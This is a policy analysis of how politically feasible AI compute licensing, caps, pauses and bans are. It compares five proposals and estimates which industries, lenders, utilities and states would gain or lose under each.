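# The Political Feasibility of AI Compute Caps, Licensing and Pauses

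## What licensing, caps and pauses on computing power would require

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it, so some researchers have proposed limiting advanced AI by limiting compute. The proposals range from requiring a government licence for large groups of AI chips, to setting a legal ceiling on the compute a developer may use, to halting the training of stronger systems internationally. Supporters think such limits would buy time to make powerful AI safe. Opponents argue that a slower pace would sacrifice economic growth, new medicines and national advantage. Whether any government could adopt the limits and make them last is a separate question from whether they are wise, and the answer depends on what exactly a rule forbids, whom it covers and who checks compliance.

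### Why regulators look at compute

To train an AI model, a developer runs a neural network over vast amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. Post-training then refines the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Developers also spend heavily on experiments that customers never see. The research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took only a small share of research spending on compute at all three. A limit on single training runs therefore leaves most research compute unrestricted, which is why some newer proposals cover all research compute.

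Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. A FLOP threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Some proposals limit both total FLOP and computing speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

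Compute is an attractive target for regulation because outsiders can measure it. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, since it tracks capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and external parties can verify it. In a brief on verifying frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), the United Nations (2025) added that only a few companies have the necessary computing power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that compute can be controlled as well as measured. Software crosses borders at almost no cost, but AI chips are scarce and very hard to manufacture. Aguirre compared large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, but thought chips were easier to manage because restrictions can be built into them.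 A manufacturer could make chips that work only in a known location, connect only to listed partners, or stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renews permission.

Setting the right threshold matters more for a compute cap than for the use Heim and Koessler proposed, which was to trigger scrutiny. A mistake there leads to some extra paperwork, while a mistake in a legal limit can keep a product off the market. Mistakes are likely because compute is, as Aguirre conceded, a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

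Compute is also a shifting proxy for capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which this requirement fell by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. After three years, a training run of the same size would achieve what once took 27 times as much compute.

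### From reporting to a ban

The possible rules form a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Reporting: a developer must disclose how much compute it uses, and perhaps for what.
2. Testing: it must also let someone examine its models for dangerous abilities, usually before release.
3. Licensing: it may not train a large model, or may not build or run a large cluster of chips, until a regulator agrees.
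4. A cap: the law sets a ceiling on compute, which applies however safe the developer believes its model to be.
5. A pause: training or improvement above a stated level stops, for a set time or until certain conditions hold.
6. A ban: the prohibition has no planned end.

Reporting and testing requirements leave a developer free to use its chips as it likes. Under licensing and stricter measures, the state can forbid a developer to use compute that it already has or could buy. The term "stringent compute regime" covers licensing and anything stricter. Some proposals in Congress would not even require reporting. According to Common Dreams, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. Under the bill, a federal standards institute would publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

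The terms "licence", "cap" and "pause" are only a rough guide to how strict a rule would be. A licence with strict enough conditions works as a cap, and a very high cap may restrict nobody. "Pause" is especially loose. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centers but leave developers free to train on the clusters they already have.

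Licences also depend more on an official's judgement than caps do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options from a forecasting group, preferred in principle a regime in which outside assessors judge the risk at each company, because it would slow development only where slowing reduces danger. But it acknowledged that such a regime is more open to political abuse. A limit on compute applies to every frontier company alike, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. A developer deciding which rule to fight hardest may care more about the risk of being singled out than about the average cost.

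Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every rule stricter than reporting, short of switching the chips off, depends on verified records of what the chips are doing, because the obvious way to cheat is to run forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If Lifland is right, a reporting requirement would also create most of the system needed for a cap, which gives opponents of caps some reason to resist it.

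### Five designs

The most detailed proposal, and one of the strictest, is a November 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at this nonprofit expect that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the existing frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much, and Scher and his co-authors count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. A grandfathering exemption would let people go on using those models, but nobody could give one more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

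For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the proposal would allow exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The rule on chips would make the rule on training enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a facility declared to a new international technical body, and someone who stayed under that limit would need two years to complete a forbidden training run. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate the larger clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and need the body's approval before moving chips. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to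 join or that cheat, and could then disrupt a project by other means. The United States and China would also need a way to verify each other's compliance, which is a large problem in itself.

Scher and colleagues propose two ways to deal with the drift in thresholds. First, the head of the technical body could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore let the agreement loosen by withholding its consent. Second, the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms, so that the drift slows or stops. They say they are not excited about restricting research but regard it as unavoidable. Scientists would probably like this part least, but without it the rest of the agreement would weaken over time.

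Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher. He proposes that every country hosting AI systems limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. National law would impose the limits, and locks on the chips would help enforce them. He thinks verification would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. He accepts that the United States and China would each first have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

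A cap at that height would not affect most of the industry. Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit is unlikely to stop general-purpose AI strong enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He relies instead on tiered licences, which developers would earn by showing that their systems are safe, and on strict legal liability for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Much of the political fight would then be over the licences and the liability, with the cap as a backstop.

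Both designs target the scale of AI models, whereas Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, targets the research behind them. The argument starts with the problem that chips and algorithms keep improving during a short pause, such as a six-month halt on large training runs, so developers can jump ahead faster than before when it ends. This stored-up progress is called an overhang. A pause that comes too early may add no time in the period shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when safety work would be most useful.

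Calero would therefore cap the compute that each company may spend on research and development (R&D) in a year, tax that compute at a rate that rises as the company nears the cap, and limit the size of single training runs as a backstop. A company whose case for its safety measures was approved would get a larger allowance. If mass unemployment became the problem, a separate tax on the use of the most capable models would slow job losses. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, and offers the scheme in case it is. The essay sets no cap level or tax rate and leaves the decisions to "some centralized body". Calero acknowledges that firms might evade the rules by splitting into smaller entities or relabeling research as inference.

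*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, sets out a related plan for "pacing" AI, which means slowing the rate at which frontier AI improves without stopping it. First, each frontier developer would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish each purpose's share of compute after an outside auditor had checked the figures. Then it would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In the plan's example, a company cuts this share from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 percent to 51 percent.

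They estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI at runaway speed. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. They do not think a year would be enough, and would use it to put something more durable in place. MIRI's agreement is one of the two candidates they name.

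Of the five designs, this is the easiest to get developers to agree to. They keep all their chips and sell more of what the chips produce, and because the limit is a percentage, the permitted amount of research grows whenever a company buys more hardware. Enforcement is also softer. In the fuller version that Dean and Larsen (2026) posted under the same title a day earlier, companies might report publicly every two weeks, at first within the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later through a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

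Limits on capabilities research depend on what counts as such research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, noted that the only simple and robust definition would count all of an AI company's work. They proposed a narrower one to leave room for safety research and serving customers, and advised regulators to err on the side of counting too much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, judged such limits easy to agree to and fairly easy to game, and the two qualities are surely connected.

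The same group has listed stricter and looser variants. In August it suggested that Washington could require companies to devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, or could bar them from using models less than nine months old in their AI research. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would turn the rule into a pause. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly preferred the cap to the nine-month type of delay, but thought the two were close enough that political feasibility should decide between them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has a more cautious version that would shift resources only after automated AI research crossed a defined risk threshold.

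The fifth design is the only one proposed by legislators. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would "permanently ban" superintelligent AI (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

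The summary contains no FLOP threshold. It defines superintelligence by ability, and includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Scher and colleagues, like many in the field, call a system at human level artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Read literally, the permanent ban might therefore cover a product already on sale, which would give every frontier developer a reason to oppose the bill, whatever its chances in Congress. Companies usually gain when a new regulator is slow to start work, but under the bill's pause they could not resume until the regulator had started.

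### Adoption, enforcement and survival

In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offer a rough general definition, that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. A compute limit would have to pass three tests to meet it. The first is adoption, or whether the people with the power to approve the limit would do so, by a vote, a signature or a company's decision. The second is enforcement, or whether anyone could detect and punish violations without imposing burdens the public would reject. The third is survival, or whether the rule would stay in force and remain effective after elections, lawsuits, fading public attention and technical change.

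A design can do well on one test and badly on another. Voluntary disclosures need only a few companies to agree, but a company can stop publishing when a rival pulls ahead. The MIRI draft has detailed enforcement provisions but concedes that the political will to adopt it does not exist. A fixed FLOP cap could remain law for a decade while better algorithms made it ineffective. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, legislators or regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds annually to keep it equally strict, and each cut would reopen the fight over adoption. Calero adds that pressure on a slowdown builds with time. As the overhang grows, it becomes cheaper to reach the forbidden level, and there is more to gain from breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development.

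In political science, a standard way to judge whether a policy can be adopted is to identify the veto players. George Tsebelis defined these in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is required to change the status quo. For an ordinary American law, they are the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president. In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis showed why policy becomes harder to change as these players grow more numerous or further apart in ideology. An agreement between the United States and China would also need the consent of the Chinese government, which is ideologically distant from the American one.

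Rules that are harder to adopt are usually also harder to repeal. A statute that took three consents to pass takes three to repeal, while an executive order takes only the president's signature, and the next president can cancel it the same way. A government that limits compute in a hurry, for instance after an accident, may therefore have to choose between acting quickly and making the limits last.

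Companies cannot formally veto legislation, but they can press those who can, and being few in number helps them do so. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation, which he restates in *collective action* (Olson 2008). When a benefit goes to a very large group, each member enjoys it whether or not they helped to win it, so most members do not help. A small group has much less trouble getting its members to help, since each has a lot at stake and the group can reward those who contribute.

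Suppose, with invented figures, that a cap would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the cap would be worth having. Yet each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it, while no citizen has reason to give up more than $50 worth of time, and most will give none. People in a large group do contribute when it takes almost no effort. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but signing a statement takes far less effort than lobbying for years over the text of a bill.

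Olson's argument describes a tendency, and compute limits fit it imperfectly. The benefit is even more scattered than in the example, because it is uncertain and falls partly on people in other countries. The losers also may not all oppose the limits. Calero points out that a cap on each company's research constrains only the leading companies and lets the others catch up, so a firm in fourth place might quietly welcome a rule that the firm in first place would spend heavily to defeat. Much of each design's feasibility therefore depends on who would lose money and whose consent it requires.

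| Design | Who would enforce it | Consent needed to adopt it | Consent needed to keep it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: no training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large clusters registered | An international technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | The US and Chinese governments, then nearly all others; Taiwan, as the main producer of AI chips | Washington and Beijing, each with a veto over every change |
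| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human: caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with tiered licences | National regulators, with locks on the chips | Lawmakers or executives wherever AI systems run; the US and China for worldwide reach | Chip makers, and governments willing to lower the caps |
| Calero: a yearly cap and rising tax on research compute | A central body, not yet specified | A legislature, since the plan includes a tax | The officials who set the cap and the rate |
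| Larsen and Dean: audited disclosures and a 15 percent limit on capabilities research | Independent auditors, later perhaps a regulator | Each frontier developer; lawmakers if it becomes compulsory | Every developer that could gain by leaving, until a law binds them all |
| Sanders and Casar: a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A new cabinet-level agency | The House, the Senate and the president | Later Congresses, which would fund the agency, and the courts; other governments for a worldwide ban |

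## Which industries would lose money, and how much

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, mostly on AI. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

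A compute limit could take some of this money from the companies that make, house, power and finance AI chips. But some kinds of limit would barely affect these companies, and a few suppliers might gain.

### Where the money goes

AI developers are at one end of the supply chain, and some own few chips. OpenAI mostly rents its compute from cloud companies on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The cloud companies buy the chips and run the data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda specialize in AI.

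Nvidia, the biggest seller of AI chips, designs its chips but has Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make them. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. The chipmakers' suppliers include ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon, and Soitec, a French maker of specialized silicon wafers.

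Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 percent to data centers. If the same split held for all four companies, suppliers of servers and networking equipment would receive roughly $470 billion this year, and builders and their suppliers about $260 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because the total includes things like Amazon's warehouses. Only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter was for its cloud business.

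The companies used to pay for all this comfortably out of their profits. Over the past twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun.

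Total AI debt is hard to measure because much of the borrowing is on other companies' books. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of two data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Its partners own the rest, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings open in 2028 and 2029. If a compute limit made those buildings less useful, Meta would still owe rent until the leases ended.

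AI's share of American economic growth depends heavily on how one measures it. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, with business investment up 12.7 percent and spending on information processing equipment up 37.4 percent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker attributed the growth in investment almost entirely to AI. Business investment makes up roughly a seventh of the American economy, so its rise would account for about half of the growth in the first estimate.

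But the United States imports many of the chips and computers, and imports are subtracted in calculating gross domestic product (GDP). In the government's revised figures, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as spending on computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). AI's direct share of growth could therefore be anywhere from about half to almost nothing. Opponents of compute limits would cite the high figure and supporters the low one, and both would have some justification. Building data centers and power stations is the part of the boom that most clearly earns money inside the United States, but Econbrowser's calculation does not separate it out.

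Baker thinks gains in share prices have driven much of the recent growth in consumer spending. If a compute limit caused AI shares to fall sharply, households with no connection to the industry could also lose money and spend less, and shops could lose money as a result.

### What investors did on September 14

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of frontier models so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. When American markets opened on Monday, investors had their first chance to trade on the possibility that the leading developers might slow down.

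Nvidia's shares fell 3.36 percent, which cut the company's market value by about $177 billion. Soitec lost 12.58 percent and ASML's New York shares lost 7.25 percent, while the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, lost only 0.56 percent. These figures come from 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Associated Press gave the same figures for Nvidia and the Nasdaq, rounded to one decimal place (Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). ASML's Amsterdam shares fell 6.1 percent, according to *Europas Börsen schließen tiefer* (2026), a report on the European close by the Austrian news agency APA.

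All 30 stocks in the main American semiconductor index fell, and the index lost 5.86 percent, according to *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), a report from the Chinese finance portal 金融界. Shares in SK Hynix fell more than 7 percent, and shares in Corning, which makes the optical fiber that connects servers, fell 13.74 percent.

One likely reason some suppliers' shares fell further than Nvidia's is that their sales depend on their customers' growth. Suppose a chip manufacturer has been increasing its output by 30 percent a year and then holds it steady. It sells as many chips as before but no longer needs extra machines, so the equipment maker sells it only repairs and replacements. A slowdown that flattened Nvidia's sales could therefore cut ASML's deeply. The order of the losses is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Soitec is also much smaller than Nvidia, and small companies'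 shares tend to move more on any news.

Shares in some of Nvidia's largest customers rose instead. By late morning Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta 1.4 percent, although Amazon was down 1.6 percent (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). The split lasted until the close, when the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta was up 2.79 percent and the technology sector was down 1.67 percent (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026).

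Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell. If the four companies spent a quarter less than the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects in 2027, they would save $250 billion, about four times their free cash flow over the past year. But Luria probably overstates how quickly they could stop. Alphabet would still have to honor its $924 billion of purchase commitments unless a new law or its suppliers released it.

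### How far to trust one day's prices

Investors got a lot of other bad news on the same Monday. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds briefly touched 5 percent, and most traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent, but Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. Nvidia had already fallen about 5 percent over the previous four trading days.

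Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Nvidia's, a crude way to remove the effect of the day's general news, leaves 2.8 percentage points, or about $147 billion of Nvidia's market value. Even this is not a large sum by these companies' standards. Nvidia had gained about $440 billion on August 27 after it forecast strong revenue. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet lost $500 billion on October 29 after disappointing results.

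A bigger difficulty is that a share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much they expect it to cost, and the price alone is not enough to separate the two. If the weekend's news made investors think a severe compute limit was ten percentage points more likely, a fall of 3.4 percent implies that such a limit would destroy about a third of Nvidia's value. If the news made them think it was fifty points more likely, the implied loss is only about 7 percent.

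It is also unclear what sort of slowdown investors had in mind. Luria noted that no developer had announced a halt to training. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein said that a slowdown was not a pause, that running models for customers now drives more of the demand for chips, and that demand exceeds supply, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). So although the day's prices are decent evidence of which companies investors consider most exposed to a slowdown, they don't reliably show how much any particular law would cost those companies.

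The larger fall in October is even weaker evidence about compute limits. The same chip index fell for eight straight days, its longest losing streak since 2008, because investors doubted that AI spending could continue while borrowing costs were rising (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO says AI market turmoil will pass* (2026)). CoreWeave lost a quarter of its market value in a week, and its bonds fell to prices that usually signal distress. This suggests that some of the companies most exposed to a new rule could absorb only a small loss.

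### One developer under three rules

The imaginary developer in Larsen and Dean's pacing plan can illustrate the effect of a particular rule. If it has 100 units of compute, it starts with 64 on research to make AI more capable and 19 on serving customers. The other 17 are used for safety research and monitoring for misuse, or sit idle.

Suppose the developer planned to double its compute within a year, which is cautious given CNAS's estimate that the production of AI compute is more than tripling annually. Suppose also that its chips last six years, so it replaces about 17 units a year. Without any new rule, it would then buy 117 units next year, 100 to grow and 17 to replace old chips.

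| Rule | Units for research at first | Units for customers at first | Units of new chips bought next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 64 | 19 | 117 |
| Research limited to 19 percent of compute | 19 | 51 | Between 0 and 117, depending on customers |
| Cap on single training runs | 64 | 19 | About 117 |
| Installed compute frozen at 100 units | 64 | 19 | 17 |

**A limit on the research share.** Under Larsen and Dean's plan, research falls to 19 units and customers get 51. The developer still has 100 units, so its suppliers lose nothing at first. Their later sales depend on whether customers want the extra compute. Customers would have to use 2.7 times as much as they do now to keep the existing chips busy in the plan's proportions. If the developer doubled its compute as planned, it would need customers for 102 units, more than five times as many as they use now. If they wanted only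 38 units, the amount they would have received from the doubling without the limit, the developer would already own more chips than it needed and would buy none.

There is good evidence that customers would buy a lot more. CNAS reported in May that the shortage of compute was forcing AI companies to restrict their customers' use or raise prices, and that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months. In October, Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. The developer could also cut its prices. Since it would be selling 51 units instead of 19, its revenue would rise unless the price per unit fell by more than 63 percent.

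The main reason for doubt is that customers may be spending more because the models keep improving. If limits on research slowed that improvement, demand might grow more slowly just when the developer needed it to grow faster. A full pause on development would make the problem worse, because with research at zero, customers would have to use up to 83 units, more than four times what they use now.

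A percentage limit also gives a developer a reason to buy chips. To get back to 64 units of research under a 19 percent limit, this developer would need about 340 units in total, and would have to find a use for the other 276. Nvidia might favor such a rule. Calero's fixed yearly cap gives developers no such reason, since buying more chips would not raise it. Chipmakers could therefore react quite differently to two rules that are equally strict in their first year.

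Developers might also need different kinds of chips. CNAS notes that the speed of a chip's memory largely determines how well it runs a finished model. If developers served more customers and did less research, the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could gain even if Nvidia's sales were flat. Investors who sold SK Hynix on September 14 either expected a different kind of slowdown or did not distinguish between computing used for research and computing used to serve customers.

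**A cap on single training runs.** Suppose the developer's largest training run takes 10 (an invented figure) of its 64 research units, and a cap cuts it to 5. The developer would probably spend the other 5 on experiments or smaller runs, so it would still want about 117 units of new chips. The suppliers that lose most might be those selling the fast connections needed to join many thousands of chips for one run. A very low cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, would stop every developer from training a new frontier model, so its effect on demand would be close to that of a full pause.

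**A cap on installed chips.** If the law froze the developer at 100 units, the developer would buy only replacements. Its purchases would fall by 85 percent, from 117 units to 17, even though it kept every chip it already had. Nvidia has the same problem as equipment makers, because its annual sales depend mostly on how fast its customers are expanding. If the four big companies' server and network budgets also fell by 85 percent, their suppliers would lose around $400 billion of sales a year. That is a crude estimate at the high end, but it suggests why Nvidia would fight a freeze much harder than a research limit. Given the size of that potential loss, the drop of only about 3 percent in Nvidia's value on September 14 suggests that investors thought a freeze very unlikely.

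Companies that already own chips might welcome a freeze. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago because AI chips are scarce. A freeze would keep them scarce, so cloud companies could charge more for the chips they already have. Their smaller rivals, which are still building, would lose their chance to catch up. Cluster licensing could cost suppliers very little or as much as a freeze, depending on how many applications officials approved.

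### Lenders, utilities, builders and states

An executive at Lambda told The Information that lenders already worry that AI chips lose their value over about six years, while cable networks last for decades, and that most of the demand may come from a handful of large customers. He thinks both worries are mistaken, and says that Lambda's public cloud business has more than 10,000 customers. However, that business brings in only about a third of Lambda's revenue.

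Any rule that leaves chips idle is expensive because chips have short working lives. A one-year shutdown would use up a sixth of a chip's life without earning any rent. The developer would lose money first, since it would still owe rent under its contracts. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走？* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. If a developer could not pay, the cloud company would lose money next, and then its lenders. A freeze on new chips could make loans secured by existing chips safer, because those chips would be worth more. Loans for half-finished data centers would be much riskier.

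Regulated electric utilities generally earn an approved return on the plants and power lines they build, so a forecast of rising demand from data centers lets them build and earn more. This gives them a strong reason to oppose a limit on the number of chips or data centers. They have little reason to care how a developer divides its compute between training models and running them, because a chip needs roughly the same power for either. If a utility built a new plant and the demand didn't arrive, its shareholders and other customers would have to share the cost.

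Building unions need a steady supply of new projects, because a finished data center employs few electricians or pipefitters. Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centers would end that supply, while a limit on research would not affect it. Some of the workers could find other jobs. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers, and says that construction of structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. If data centers stopped competing for workers, some of those other projects might go ahead. But they might be in other places, pay less or employ fewer union members, so a union leader has good reason to prefer the work that exists.

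A freeze would affect state and county budgets differently. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, exempts many of them from sales tax on their servers, while counties such as Loudoun tax the same equipment every year. A freeze would reduce the revenue a state loses to such an exemption, because companies would buy fewer new servers. But it could also reduce a county's income, because servers lose taxable value as they age and the county relies on new ones to make up the difference. Local officials may accept that loss more easily where residents already oppose data centers.

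A freeze would also help some industries. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter as data centers crowded it out (Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). CNAS cites forecasts that memory shortages and high memory prices will shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent this year. Builders, phone makers and their customers would benefit if AI companies bought less, but they are unlikely to campaign for a freeze, as Olson's argument implies. Nvidia knows exactly what it sells to AI companies, while few of these beneficiaries have any reason to think of a compute limit as a way to get cheaper phones or houses.

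Lawmakers would therefore face less opposition from the supply chain if they limited what developers do with their chips rather than how many they have. But limits on use are harder to enforce, because outsiders can count chips or see a new data center much more easily than they can tell whether chips are being used for research or to serve customers. Limits on the number of chips would cost suppliers more, unless governments found a way to compensate them.

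| Interest | Limit on research share (Larsen and Dean) | Cap on single training runs, if not very low | Freeze on installed chips | Halt to new data centers (Sanders's moratorium bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Little loss if customers buy the freed compute | Almost no loss | Would lose most sales | Would keep sales of replacements and upgrades |
| Foundries and equipment makers | Little loss if chip sales hold up | Almost no loss | Would lose most AI orders, and new factories could stand idle | Would lose orders for expansion |
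| Memory makers | Possible gain | Almost no loss | Would lose most AI sales, but could sell more to phone and computer makers | Would lose some growth |
| Large cloud companies | Gain if customers want more compute | Almost no loss | Higher rents on existing chips, but no growth | Higher rents on existing data centers, but slower growth |
| Data-center lenders | Safe while customers keep paying | Almost no loss | Existing loans safer, loans for expansion riskier | Existing loans safer, loans for unbuilt sites riskier |
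| Utilities | No change | No change | Would lose expected growth | Would lose expected growth |
| Building unions | No change | No change | Would lose most new data-center work | Would lose all new data-center work |
| States and counties | No change | No change | Lower subsidies, but a tax base that stops growing | Lower subsidies, but no new sites to tax |

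## Why AI developers now ask for limits, and what they refuse

Nvidia probably opposes compute limits because it sells AI chips. The position of frontier developers is harder to explain, because several have asked for limits that would bind them directly. Their requests have changed a lot since 2023 and usually come with conditions.

### Changing requests

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of those that broke its rules. Days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, he and two OpenAI colleagues suggested international inspections of projects above a threshold of capability or compute. They also said developers could agree to limit how fast the frontier advances each year.

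Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release a model would be "disastrous". By then, a new administration had made beating China a central aim of its AI policy, and OpenAI's competitors had grown much stronger. Senators who remember both hearings have good reason to ask how long any developer's support for a rule will last.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible". By June 2026 he wanted stronger measures, writing that a frontier model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model failed to meet high safety standards (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous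 AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block dangerous deployments and impose fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier that included an outside evaluator without the power to block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

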